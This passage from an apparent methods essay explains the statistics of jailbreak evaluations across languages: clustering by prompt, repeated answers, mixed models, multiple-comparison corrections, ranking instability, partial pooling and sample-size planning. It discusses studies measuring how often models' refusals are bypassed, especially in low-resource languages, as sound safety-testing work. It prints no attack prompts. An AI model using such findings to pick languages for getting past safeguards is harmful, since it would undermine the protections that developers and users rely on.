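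The clustered formula needs many clusters because it uses the sampled requests to estimate how much requests vary. *GYROval* (2026), a study of cultural values in language models, cites a common minimum of about 50. It reports that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests designed for a 5% false alarm rate actually have one of 8% to 12%.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the problem on real results. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 maths problems, concentrated on different numbers of templates, where problems from one template differ only in details such as names and numbers. One set of 95% intervals treated the problems as independent, and another came from a bootstrap that resampled whole templates:

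| Design (100 problems) | Coverage, problems treated as independent | Coverage, whole templates resampled |
|---|---|---|
| 50 templates × 2 problems | 92% | 97% |
| 20 templates × 5 problems | 69% | 93% |
| 10 templates × 10 problems | 51% | 85% |

In a similar test with 40 programming tasks, interval coverage from resampling whole software projects fell from 91% with eight projects to 53% with two. With one project, coverage was zero because every resample contained the same project, so the interval had no width.

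Small jailbreak studies usually have enough requests to meet the rule of 50, but 50 requests are too few when bypasses are rare. Gaikwad's experiment has 75 clusters, but as few as ten may contain a bypass, and those largely determine the clustered standard error. If no request produces a bypass, the standard error is zero. Bowyer and colleagues simulated small clustered datasets and found that intervals from the clustered formula did not reach their intended coverage. Of the methods they compared, only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each cluster reached it.

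Another remedy is to estimate ρ from earlier data. Qiu estimated it from other questions and widened the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This raised coverage to between 93% and 98% for single attempts, even with ten templates. For the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts, coverage with ten templates was only 76%. A bypass rate that counts any success in 16 attempts has the same form, so the correction may fail there too.

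Answers can cluster by translator as well as by request. If one person translated every Yoruba prompt, that person's habits affect all the Yoruba answers, and neither a formula nor a larger list of requests can separate the translator's effect from the language's. Testing several models on the same prompts doesn't create new requests. Marx and Dunaiski, for example, pooled seven models' answers to the same prompts in their chi-squared tests.

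### Asking each prompt several times

Repeated answers in the same language are another form of clustering. The variance of the average bypass rate has two parts. The between-prompt variance, σ²between, describes how much prompts differ in their own bypass rates. The within-prompt variance, σ²within, describes how much answers vary when the model gets the same prompt again. With n prompts and k answers to each:

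(standard error)² = σ²between/n + σ²within/(nk)

Collecting more answers per prompt reduces only the within-prompt part of the variance. Suppose the bypass rate is 10% and half the variance lies between prompts. The variance of a single answer is then 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. For 50 prompts with 20 answers each, the standard error is √(0.045/50 + 0.045/1,000), or 3.1 percentage points. Treating the 1,000 answers as independent would give √(0.09/1,000), or 0.95 points, less than a third of the correct value.

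| Prompts | Answers per prompt | Total answers | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 4.2 |
| 50 | 5 | 250 | 3.3 |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 3.1 |
| 50 | No limit | No limit | 3.0 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 3.0 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.95 |

In this example, 100 prompts asked once are as informative as 50 prompts asked any number of times.

How quickly repetition stops helping depends on ρ, which for repeated answers is the between-prompt share of the variance. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 16 models 99 programming problems, five times each, under each of two prompt templates. The median ρ was 0.74, and on average about 80% of problems had the same result on all five runs. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the median model's interval by only 14%. Other kinds of repetition give very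 different values:

| What the answers share | Source | ρ | Value of ten answers, in independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A programming problem, asked repeatedly | Zhou and colleagues | 0.74 | 1.3 |
| A template for maths problems | Qiu | 0.74 | 1.3 |
| A maths question, translated into ten languages | Miller | 0.28 | 2.8 |
| A software project that the tasks come from | Qiu | 0.04 | 7.5 |

These values come from tests of ability, and none should be used in place of a ρ measured in a jailbreak study. ρ also depends on temperature. Zhou and colleagues used a low temperature of 0.3 for most models, and answers to the same problem usually vary more at higher temperatures, so repetition could help more there. Zhang and colleagues found that models answered most consistently in English, which suggests that ρ can also differ between languages.

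There are still good reasons to repeat prompts. With one answer per prompt, a researcher can't separate the two parts of the variance, and Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs were enough for a useful estimate. Repetition can also save money when a new prompt is expensive, as it is when native speakers have to check translations. They give the best number of answers per prompt as:

k = √((σ²within/σ²between) × (cost of a prompt/cost of an answer))

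If the two variances are equal and preparing a prompt costs 25 times as much as getting and judging one answer, the best number of answers per prompt is five.

Repeated answers to the same prompt are easily mistaken for independent ones. In a study of how much chance affects reported bypass rates, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) calculated Wilson intervals as if 1,000 prompts with five random seeds each were 5,000 independent observations. At a bypass rate of 50%, this gives a margin of ±1.4 points. If half the variance lies between prompts, the design effect is 3 and the margin should be ±2.4 points. The number of prompts matters more than the number of seeds, and another passage in the paper describes the evaluation set as having only ten prompts. With ten prompts, the margin at a 50% rate would be at least ±20 points under the same assumption, however many seeds were used.

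For the Claude 2 model card, which Kaur discusses, Anthropic collected five responses to each of 328 prompts, and four prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The rate per prompt is validly calculated as 4 out of 328, with a 95% interval of 0.3% to 3.1%. But we can't calculate the share of all 1,640 responses that were harmful, because the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. A study that repeats prompts should report both the number of prompts that led to a harmful response and the total number of harmful responses.

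The safest approach is to average the results for each prompt before calculating anything else. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of how narrow training can make a model misbehave more widely, groups each prompt with its paraphrases and all the answers to them. In one analysis, this reduces 670 answers to 52 units. To compare two languages, a researcher can calculate each prompt's bypass rate in both languages, subtract one from the other, and base the standard error on how much those differences vary across prompts. McNemar's test no longer applies directly, because a prompt's result in each language can now be a rate, such as 3 out of 20, instead of a single success or failure.

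### Mixed models with prompts as random effects

Averaging works well when every prompt has the same number of answers in every language. When some answers are missing, or several people label each response, a mixed model is more flexible. It is a regression that gives every prompt its own underlying difficulty. For one model tested in several languages, it has the form:

log odds of a bypass = a + b(language) + u(prompt)

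Here a is the baseline and b is the effect of the language. The u values are random effects, meaning the regression treats them as draws from a bell curve and estimates its width. A prompt with few answers gets an estimate closer to the average.

*Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026), a study of jailbreaks in different languages and in text and images, uses a Bayesian model of this type with random effects for both prompts and human raters. Psycholinguists have long used this method for experiments in which many participants read many of the same sentences. *DEPART* (2026) applies it to results from 7 models in 54 languages on about 18 benchmarks. *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution* (2026), which covers ordinary tasks, instead estimates a separate fixed value for every prompt and clusters the standard errors.

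The odds ratio from a mixed model compares languages on the same prompt, and it can be larger than the odds ratio calculated from the overall rates. Suppose half the prompts have a bypass rate of 10% in English and 25% in Swahili, and the other half have rates of 75% and 90%. The odds ratio is 3 for every prompt, but the overall rates are 42.5% and 57.5%, which give an odds ratio of 1.8. Both are correct, and they are usually much closer when bypasses are rare. Readers still need to know which one a study reports.

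This simple model also assumes that changing the language multiplies the odds of a bypass by the same amount for every prompt, but translation may make some prompts much more likely to succeed and others less likely. The model can allow for this with a random effect for each combination of prompt and language, but one yes-or-no answer per combination gives almost no information for estimating it. A mixed model also doesn't solve the problem of sparse data. If English has no bypasses, the estimated odds ratio is infinite without a prior, as in an ordinary regression.

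### When the prompts are a sample and when they are the target

All these corrections assume that the researcher wants to learn about requests beyond the ones tested. Psychologists argued over the same assumption decades ago. To find out whether people recognise nouns faster than verbs, for example, an experimenter might show 20 of each to many participants. The usual analysis allowed for the possibility that other participants would respond differently, but not that other words would give different results. Clark (1973), in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, argued that such an experiment supports a conclusion only about those 40 words. To generalise to other nouns and verbs, the analysis has to treat the words as a random sample too.

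Ignoring variation between prompts can greatly increase the rate of false alarms. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson found by simulation that analyses which ignored one source of variation could, in extreme cases, produce at least ten times the intended rate. The increase can be as large when comparing bypass rates. Suppose two languages have the same true bypass rate of 10%, and a researcher draws a different set of 50 prompts for each and collects 20 answers per prompt. If half the variance is between prompts, a test that treats all the answers as independent will find a significant difference about 55% of the time, instead of 5%.

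Using the same prompts in both languages removes much of this error. *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* (Raaijmakers et al., 1999) made a similar point in reply to how psychologists had applied Clark's argument. If experimenters carefully match the words across conditions, or use the same words in each, differences between words are unlikely to be mistaken for an effect of the condition. For bypass rates, the remaining risk is that the effect of language varies from request to request. One set of fifty requests may include several that translation softens, while another includes none. A paired analysis accounts for this by using the variation in prompt-by-prompt differences, so it is still necessary even when the requests match perfectly.

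Sometimes, however, the tested prompts are the only ones of interest. For example, a developer may want to know whether a new version of a model fails more often than the old one on a fixed internal list. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the listed questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. NIST's summary of that work, *New Report*, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

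For a fixed list, the between-prompt variance drops out of the formula, because another study would use the same prompts. In the example of 50 prompts with 20 answers each, the standard error falls from 3.1 points to 0.67. Treating all 1,000 answers as independent gives 0.95, which is too small for generalising to new prompts and too large for describing these 50. In Zhou and colleagues' programming data, the pooled interval was likewise about half the correct width for new problems and twice the correct width for the fixed list.

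If a model always gave the same answer to the same prompt, its results on a fixed list of prompts would have no sampling error. Eight bypasses in Swahili and none in English would be the exact result for those 75 requests, assuming correct labels, and a p-value would add nothing. But the claim that refusals fail more often in Swahili is about requests that nobody has tested yet, so a researcher who makes it has to treat the prompts as a sample and include the variation between them in the interval.

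## Comparing many languages and harm categories

Suppose a model has the same true bypass rate of 5% in ten languages, and a researcher tests it with 50 harmful requests in each. The chance that at least one language will have a measured rate of 12% or more is 32%, and the chance that at least one will have no bypasses at all is 55%. In a typical table of results, the highest rate would be 10% and the lowest zero. A reader could easily conclude that the model is risky in one language and safe in another. These figures treat the languages as independent. If every language gets the same requests, such extremes are somewhat less likely but still common.

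Dividing the results by type of harm leaves fewer requests behind each bypass rate, so chance produces larger differences. If 50 requests in each of ten languages are split equally among five harm categories, the table has 50 cells with ten requests each. Even if the true bypass rate is 5% in every cell, there is a 44% chance that at least one cell will show a rate of 30% or more, and about 30 cells will show zero. Some studies compare far more languages. *Evaluating and Mitigating Linguistic Discrimination in Large Language Models* (2024) calculates a bypass rate for each of 74 languages, which makes 2,701 possible pairs. If no two languages differed, testing every pair at the 5% level would still produce about 135 significant differences.

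### Star signs and heart attacks

Medical researchers have learned to distrust results from subgroups, which are parts of the data that they analyse separately. The best-known warning comes from ISIS-2, a trial of 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks. Over five weeks, 804 of the 8,587 patients on aspirin died of vascular causes, compared with 1,016 of the 8,600 on a placebo. Aspirin reduced the odds of death by 23%, a difference too large for chance to plausibly explain. The researchers then divided the patients by star sign. EBCTCG's *Three examples, one hypothetical and two real, of apparent "interactions"* reports that aspirin seemed useless for people born under Gemini or Libra, with 150 deaths on aspirin and 147 on the placebo. Among people born under the other ten signs, 654 died on aspirin and 869 on the placebo.

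Doctors would not withhold aspirin from patients because they were born under Libra. Each star sign had only about 150 deaths, so the estimates for individual signs varied widely. Even if aspirin worked equally well for everyone, it would have roughly a 55% chance of appearing harmful in at least one of the twelve signs.

EBCTCG gives another example from ISIS-1, an earlier trial of the heart drug atenolol. In the first two days, atenolol appeared to reduce deaths by 71% among people born under Leo and by an average of 24% among people born under the other signs. The benefit was not significant for any of those other signs individually. When the researchers counted deaths over the first week instead, the benefit was significant only for Scorpio.

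"This model is especially weak on fraud requests in Thai" is the same kind of claim if the researcher looked through 50 cells and reported the one with the highest bypass rate. With a slightly stricter judge, a different cell could have the highest rate, just as the benefit moved from Leo to Scorpio with longer follow-up. A cell with no bypasses is equally poor evidence that the model is safe there.

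### Significant in one subgroup but not in another

Many claims about bypass rates compare two gaps. A study might say that a model is less safe in Swahili than in English on weapons requests but not on fraud requests, or that a new filter works in Hindi but not in Yoruba. Statisticians call a difference between two gaps an interaction. Researchers often test each gap separately and treat "significant here, not significant there" as evidence of an interaction, which is a mistake. An invented example with independent requests shows why:

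| Requests | English | Swahili | Gap (percentage points) | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 4 of 100 | 13 of 100 | 9 | 3.9 | 2% |
| Fraud | 5 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 5 | 3.7 | 18% |
| Weapons gap minus fraud gap | | | 4 | 5.4 | 46% |

The gap in bypass rates between languages is statistically significant for weapons requests but not for fraud requests. However, the two gaps differ by less than one standard error, so these results give almost no reason to think that the gap depends on the type of request.

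Gelman and Stern (2006), in *The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" is not Itself Statistically Significant*, made this error widely known. They pointed out that even large differences in significance can be due to chance, not just the difference between p-values of 4.9% and 5.1%. In an example from Gelman's *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”* (2005), one experiment estimates an effect of 25 and another an effect of 10, each with a standard error of 10. The first estimate is clearly significant and the second clearly isn't, but their difference of 15 has a standard error of 14.1. *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) extends the point to p-values of 0.5% and 20%. If these come from two identical experiments, the difference between the estimates is only about 1.1 times its standard error.

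Brookes, Whitley and colleagues (2001), in *Subgroup analyses in randomised controlled trials*, simulated trials in which a treatment worked equally well in two subgroups. Testing each subgroup separately wrongly indicated a difference between them in 7% to 66% of simulations, usually because the effect was significant in only one. A direct test of the interaction gave a false positive 5% of the time, as intended. Separate tests can have high error rates because each uses only part of the data. If a trial has an 80% chance of detecting the overall effect, each half of it has about a 50% chance, so the chance that exactly one half gives a significant result is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 50%.

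Interaction tests rarely give false positives, but they often miss real interactions. In a later article, *Subgroup analyses in randomized trials* (2004), the same group reported that a trial with 80% power to detect the overall effect had only 29% power to detect an interaction of the same size. Each subgroup contains half the data, so its estimated effect has twice the variance of the overall effect. Subtracting one subgroup's effect from the other's adds their variances, so the difference has four times the overall variance and twice the standard error. The trial would need four times as many patients to detect the interaction with 80% power. For interactions less than a fifth as large as the overall effect, Brookes and colleagues estimated that it would need at least 100 times as many.

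Suppose a study has just enough requests to detect an average gap of 8 percentage points between the bypass rates in English and Swahili. If the true gap is 12 points for half of the requests and 4 points for the other half, the study has a 29% chance of detecting that the gap differs between the halves. A non-significant interaction between language and harm type is therefore weak evidence that the language gap is the same for every type of harm.

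An interaction test also doesn't protect against false positives if the researcher chose the subgroup after seeing the results. In ISIS-2, a test comparing aspirin's effect in patients born under Gemini or Libra with its effect in all other patients gives a p-value below 1%. But there are 66 ways to choose two signs out of twelve, and the researchers deliberately picked a striking pair.

### Judging a claim about one language

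Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues (2020), in *Development of the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses*, turned these lessons into a checklist called ICEMAN. They collected 36 candidate criteria from the medical literature, had a group of experts choose among them, and tried drafts on 17 users. The version for single trials has five main questions, and each has an equivalent for bypass rates:

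| Question in ICEMAN | Equivalent for a language or harm category |
|---|---|
| Did the researchers correctly predict the direction of the difference? | They wrote down before testing which language would have the higher rate |
| Does earlier evidence support it? | Another study found the same gap, ideally with other prompts |
| Does an interaction test suggest that chance is an unlikely explanation? | They tested the difference between the gaps directly |
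| Did they test only a few possible differences, or allow for the number? | They counted every language, category and model they compared, including any they left out of the paper |
| Did they avoid arbitrary cut points? | They used each language's share of training text instead of sorting languages into "low" and "high" |

Some studies group languages by their share of Common Crawl. This separates languages with nearly equal shares if they fall on either side of a boundary, and it ignores even large differences in share within a group. *Effect Modification Analyses in Individual Participant Data Meta-Analyses*, a review of medical studies, warns that such grouping reduces the power to detect interactions and that the choice of boundary can introduce bias.

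The checklist gives the p-value no more weight than the other answers and grades it at three thresholds (5%, 1% and 0.5%). The user then places the claim in one of four bands, from "very low" credibility (less than a 25% probability that the difference is real) to "high" (more than 75%). Schandelmaier and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds are arbitrary, and they do not yet know how well the bands predict which claims later studies will confirm, because researchers rarely try to replicate subgroup results.

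A claim that a model is weak on fraud in Thai, picked from 50 cells, would fail on most of these questions. Gaikwad's claim that the model had more bypasses in Swahili than in English does much better. Gaikwad expected a difference in that direction, earlier studies had found the same, there were only five comparisons with English, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But ICEMAN was designed for randomised trials, so none of its questions cover whether the judge made more mistakes in Swahili.

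### Correcting for the number of tests

If a researcher runs m independent tests and no real differences exist, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^m. This chance, called the familywise error rate, is 23% for five tests and 37% for nine, the number of comparisons with English in a ten-language study.

The Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of at least one false positive at or below 5% by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With five tests, a difference counts as significant only if its p-value is at most 1%. This works because the chance of at least one false positive can't be more than the sum of the chances for each test, which is at most 5 × 1%. That is true even when the tests are related, as they are when every language is compared with the same English answers.

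Holm's method gives the same guarantee but finds more differences. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 5%/5, the next with 5%/4, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The threshold can rise because each difference accepted as real leaves fewer comparisons that could produce a false alarm.

A researcher can instead control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the reported differences, rather than the chance of any false alarm. To keep this rate at or below 5% across five comparisons, a researcher using the Benjamini–Hochberg method compares the smallest p-value with 1%, the next with 2%, and so on up to 5%. The researcher then finds the largest p-value that meets its threshold and reports that difference and all those with smaller p-values. The guarantee holds for independent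 tests and for some kinds of positively related ones.

For the exact paired p-values from Gaikwad's study, the thresholds are:

| Compared with English | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 0.8% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Bengali | 0.8% | 1% | 1.25% | 2% |
| Hindi | 1.6% | 1% | 1.7% | 3% |
| Yoruba | 1.6% | 1% | 2.5% | 4% |
| Tagalog | 6.3% | 1% | 5% | 5% |
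| Languages kept | | 2 | 4 | 4 |

With Bonferroni, only the results for Swahili and Bengali remain significant, while the other two methods also keep Hindi and Yoruba. Hindi and Swahili differ by a single bypass, so the Bonferroni result doesn't show that Hindi is safer. The choice of test matters as much as the choice of correction. With mid-P values, which are half as large here, Bonferroni keeps four languages and Holm keeps all five.

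Holm is never worse than Bonferroni at finding differences, so there is little reason to use Bonferroni except that it is easier to do by hand. Controlling the false discovery rate is more suitable for screening, such as testing 74 languages to decide which ones deserve a closer look, because one false lead in twenty does little harm there. Controlling the familywise error rate is better when a developer will publicly name each language in which its safeguards are weaker.

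None of these corrections fixes an error that all the comparisons share. If the 75 English answers happened to include unusually few bypasses, or if the judge missed some bypasses in English, all five gaps in Gaikwad's study would be too large.

### The case against correcting

Some statisticians think that researchers should usually not make these corrections. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2008), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, argue that the corrections guard against the wrong mistake. A false alarm, in the strict sense, requires a true difference of exactly zero, and they doubt that this ever happens in social science. A model's bypass rates in Thai and Korean are also very unlikely to be exactly equal. The mistakes that matter are getting the direction of a gap wrong or badly misjudging its size. A correction widens the interval around an exaggerated estimate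 but does not change the estimate.

Corrections also make researchers miss more real differences. In a programme for premature babies at eight sites, ordinary 95% intervals showed a significant benefit at seven. With a Bonferroni correction, only four still showed one. Researchers must also decide which tests to correct together. Eight requests that succeed in Swahili and fail in English would count as significant in a study that compares five languages with English but not in one that compares seven, although the evidence about Swahili would be the same.

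These are good arguments against routinely correcting every p-value. They are less convincing when someone searches a table for its most striking result, because the search makes an extreme result likely. A single comparison planned in advance needs no correction. If the researcher chooses which languages to headline after seeing the results, they should use Holm's method or, better, the partial pooling that Gelman and colleagues recommend, which changes the estimates themselves.

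### Why rankings of languages are unstable

Readers of a table of bypass rates may ask which language is worst. British newspapers encouraged the same kind of comparison between fertility clinics in the 1990s, when a public authority began to publish their success rates. In *Reliability of league tables of in vitro fertilisation clinics*, Marshall and Spiegelhalter (1998) examined 52 clinics that had started about 25,700 treatments in a year, 14.5% of which led to a live birth. Success rates ranged from 5% to 24%, and 18 clinics were significantly above or below the national average. But Marshall and Spiegelhalter could confidently place only one clinic in the bottom quarter and five in the top quarter.

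Small clinics were especially hard to rank. One clinic came sixth from the top with a success rate of 21.5%, but it had started only 82 treatments and might not have belonged in the top half. Large clinics near the middle were also hard to rank, because many others had similar rates. A clinic with 1,315 treatments came 25th from the bottom, with a 95% interval from 15th to 36th. Another clinic fell 22 places in a year after its success rate dropped by 4.2 percentage points, a change that was not statistically significant.

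Marshall and Spiegelhalter used simulation to put an interval around each clinic's rank. They drew a plausible true rate for each clinic from a distribution that reflects the uncertainty in its result, ranked the clinics by those rates, and repeated this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of a clinic's simulated ranks form its interval. The share of repetitions in which a clinic ranks first estimates the probability that it has the best true rate.

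The same method works for languages. For the six in Gaikwad's experiment, drawing from Bayesian posteriors with uniform priors gives these results:

| Language | Bypasses (of 75) | Probability of having the highest true rate | 95% interval for the rank (1 = highest rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 8 | 29% | 1 to 5 |
| Bengali | 8 | 29% | 1 to 5 |
| Hindi | 7 | 18% | 1 to 5 |
| Yoruba | 7 | 18% | 1 to 5 |
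| Tagalog | 5 | 5% | 1 to 5 |
| English | 0 | Almost 0% | 6 |

The data support ranking English last, with a probability of about 98%, but support hardly any other conclusion about the order. The calculation treats the languages as independent. If the results for each request are available, it is better to resample whole requests, keeping each request's answers in all six languages together, and rank the languages each time.

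### Partial pooling

The highest rate in a table is usually too high and the lowest too low, because they are extreme partly by chance. Partial pooling corrects for this by moving each language's estimate towards the average across languages, with estimates from small samples moving furthest.

Suppose the average bypass rate across many languages is 8%, and the true rates vary around it with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The beta distribution with that average and spread is Beta(3.6, 41.4). With this as the prior, the pooled estimate for a language with x bypasses in n requests is:

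(x + 3.6)/(n + 45)

| Observed bypasses | Observed rate | Weight on the language's own data | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 50 | 0% | 53% | 3.8% |
| 8 of 50 | 16% | 53% | 12.2% |
| 0 of 500 | 0% | 92% | 0.7% |
| 80 of 500 | 16% | 92% | 15.3% |

Pooling moves the estimates about halfway to the average with 50 requests, but barely moves them with 500. It also gives a finite ratio between two languages when one has no bypasses. For example, if one language has 8 bypasses in 50 requests and the other has none in 50, the pooled rates differ by a factor of 3.2.

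The researcher has to estimate the 4-point spread from the same table. If each language has 50 requests and the observed rates have a standard deviation of 5.5 points, their variance is about 30. Sampling error alone would produce a variance of about 14. The remaining 16 is the estimated variance of the true rates, which gives a standard deviation of 4 points.

In Gaikwad's study, the observed bypass rates in the five languages other than English have a standard deviation of 1.6 points, less than the 3.4 points expected from chance alone. The estimated spread of the true rates is therefore zero, and the best single estimate for each of the five languages is their shared average of 9.3%. Five languages are too few to show that the true spread is zero, so a full Bayesian analysis would average over a range of plausible spreads. The shared average should exclude English because developers do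 most of their safety training in English, which is a good reason to expect its rate to differ from the others.

Pooling makes significant differences rarer when languages have similar bypass rates. In the published version of their paper, *Don’t Worry About Multiple Comparisons*, Gelman, Hill and Yajima simulated a study of exam coaching in eight schools where the true effects differed only slightly. Ordinary tests found 7% of the comparisons between schools significant, and only 63% of those were in the right direction. With partial pooling, 0.5% were significant, and 89% of those were in the right direction. When groups differ a lot, pooling has little effect. For average maths scores in US states, it found a larger number of clear differences than a false discovery rate correction did.

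Pooled estimates can mislead safety decisions. If a model is much easier to jailbreak in one language, and a researcher has only 50 requests in it, pooling will make that language's bypass rate look closer to average than it is. A developer deciding where to test further should look at the upper end of each language's interval as well as the pooled estimate.

### Zhang and colleagues' model of 61 configurations

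Zhang and colleagues applied a more elaborate form of partial pooling in May 2026. They took the 315 prompts from Deng and colleagues' study, each in ten languages, and ran every language version ten times on each of 61 model configurations. The configurations were 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, each run at up to four temperature and sampling settings. This produced about 1.9 million answers (315 × 10 × 10 × 61).

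Their aim was to separate several causes that a bypass rate mixes together. A model might fail in Bengali because its safeguards are weak in general, because it handles Bengali badly, or because one prompt works differently in translation. They used item response theory, which examiners developed to estimate the ability of pupils and the difficulty of questions from the same set of answers. Here the models are the pupils, the prompts are the questions, and a safe answer counts as correct. For prompt i, model j and language L:

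P(safe) = σ(αᵢ × [(θⱼ + δⱼL) − (βᵢ + γL + τᵢL)])

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. The other terms are:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θⱼ (theta) | How robust the model's safeguards are in general |
| δⱼL (delta) | How much more or less robust this model is in this language |
| βᵢ (beta) | How hard the prompt is to handle safely in English |
| γL (gamma) | How much harder the language is for models in general |
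| τᵢL (tau) | How much harder this prompt is in this language, beyond what the other terms explain |
| αᵢ (alpha) | How sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones |

English is the baseline, so its δ, γ and τ are all zero. For example, if a model has average robustness (θ = 0.92) and a prompt has average sharpness (α = 2.72) and a β of −0.3, the probability of an unsafe answer in English is 3.5%. With a τ of 0.58, the average for badly translated prompts, it rises to 15%.

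The answers alone can't determine all these terms. Raising γ for Bengali by 1 and lowering every Bengali τ by 1 would leave all the predictions unchanged. To fix the scale, Zhang and colleagues chose 40 "anchor" prompts that seemed to behave most alike across languages and gave them a prior that holds τ close to zero. The other prompts have a horseshoe prior, which pulls most values of τ almost to zero but lets a few stay large. In simulations, choosing anchors this way worked well when language-specific gaps were evenly split between the two directions. When half the prompts had gaps in the same direction, 60% of the chosen anchors were faulty, which is worse than choosing at random. The answers also can't distinguish a shift in δ that all models share from a shift in γ, so only the priors determine whether a difference is attributed to the models being weaker in a language or to the language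 being harder.

Given a random pair of held-out answers, one safe and one unsafe, the full model rated the safe one as more likely to be safe 94% of the time, compared with 89% for a simple table of rates by prompt and language. It scored 87.5% on a language it had not seen. The score was the same without τ, so this result supports the general terms for models and prompts. For an unseen family of models, the simple table did slightly better than the full model (86% against 83%).

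Models that refuse requests in one harm category tend to refuse them in the others. A single factor accounted for most of the variation, although the evidence was weaker on a second set of prompts, XSafety. This supports pooling across categories, because a model's overall rate helps estimate its rate in each one.

Zhang and colleagues also report that the largest language-specific gaps cluster in physical harms such as theft and weapons. Among the 100 largest values of τ, the 18 for theft had the highest average, 4.0. But at least seven of the 18 come from one prompt, the request about hot-wiring a car, whose Bengali translation was wrong. Without those seven, the average for theft falls to 2.1, lower than for most other categories.

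Surprisingly, 22 of the 61 configurations failed most often in English. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek configurations and two of the five Claude configurations. OpenAI's models more often had their highest bypass rates in Swahili or Javanese, as earlier studies would predict. The Grok result does not seem to be due to poor comprehension. In a check of Grok's answers in English and three low-resource languages, only about 2% showed a failure to understand, and leaving them out changed the bypass rates by less than one percentage point.

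The evidence that Grok's bypass rate differs between languages is strong, though far less precise than 1.9 million answers might suggest. The rate was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali, with 50,400 answers in each language. These answers all come from the same 315 prompts, so they are not independent. If each prompt either always or never succeeded in a given language, with no relation between the languages, the 9.7-point gap would have a standard error of 3.0 points, compared with 0.24 points if every answer were independent. Even with the larger standard error, the gap would be more than three standard errors from zero. The gap was much larger in the Grok models that answer without a separate reasoning step (35.4% in English against 18.8% in Bengali) than in those that reason first (10.0% against 6.8%).

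The evidence for the other reversals is much weaker. DeepSeek's overall bypass rate was about 3%, or about nine of the 315 prompts, so a few prompts could decide which of the ten languages had the highest rate. Its four configurations are the same model at different temperatures, and Zhang and colleagues found that changing the settings hardly affected a model's estimated robustness. When they used only one configuration per model, six of the 16 models failed most often in English, compared with the one or two we would expect if all ten languages were equally safe. But four of those six are Grok models, which come from one company and probably share much of their training.

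On XSafety, 22 of 53 configurations failed most often in English, which Zhang and colleagues regard as confirmation. But eight of the Grok configurations no longer showed the reversal, and eight GPT configurations now did. Some change was likely, because XSafety has different prompts and six different languages, and each configuration answered each prompt only once. Together, the two sets of results are good evidence that English is not always the safest language, but poor evidence about which models are weakest in English. Because they cover only five companies' models, they also can't show how common the pattern is among language models in general.

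## Working out how many prompts are needed

A researcher has to choose the number of prompts before collecting any data, but the choice rests on the same formulas that later produce the intervals and p-values. The researcher decides how much uncertainty is acceptable and works backwards to the number of prompts. The answer depends heavily on what the study is for:

| Aim | True bypass rates | Prompts per language |
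|---|---|---|
| A 95% chance of finding at least one bypass | 2% | 149 |
| An 80% chance of detecting a gap | 2% and 6% | 373 |
| Measuring the rate ratio to within a factor of two either way | 2% and 6% | about 520 |
| An 80% chance of showing that neither rate is more than twice the other | 2% and 2% | about 1,750 |

These figures assume that the prompts are independent, that each language has its own sample, and that the judge makes no mistakes.

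### Finding any failure

If the true bypass rate is p, the chance of at least one bypass in n prompts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A 95% chance of seeing one therefore requires 59 prompts if the rate is 5%, 299 if it is 1% and 2,995 if it is 0.1%. These numbers are about 3/p, which is the rule of three solved for n. Kaur calculates that a test with AdvBench's 520 prompts would miss a 1% failure rate only 0.5% of the time but would miss a 0.1% rate 59% of the time. The chance of a miss is higher if many prompts come from the same template.

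A prompt list long enough to find failures can be far too short to compare failure rates. Kaur also calculated the power of eight safety test suites, which is their chance of producing a significant result if the harm rate fell from 1% to 0.5%. AdvBench's power was 22.6%, and the largest suite, with 2,100 questions, reached 59.3%. A two-sided test would need 4,670 prompts per group for 80% power. Kaur was comparing two models, but the same calculation applies to two languages.

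### Detecting a gap

For two independent samples with true rates p₁ and p₂, Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, gives the usual formula for the number in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 comes from asking for 80% power. With 1.96 alone, the expected gap would equal the significance threshold, so half of all studies would miss it.

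| True rates | Prompts per language | Expected bypasses | Prompts per language with ten corrected comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 30% | 59 | 6 and 18 | 100 |
| 5% and 10% | 432 | 22 and 43 | 730 |
| 2% and 6% | 373 | 7 and 22 | 630 |
| 1% and 3% | 765 | 8 and 23 | 1,300 |

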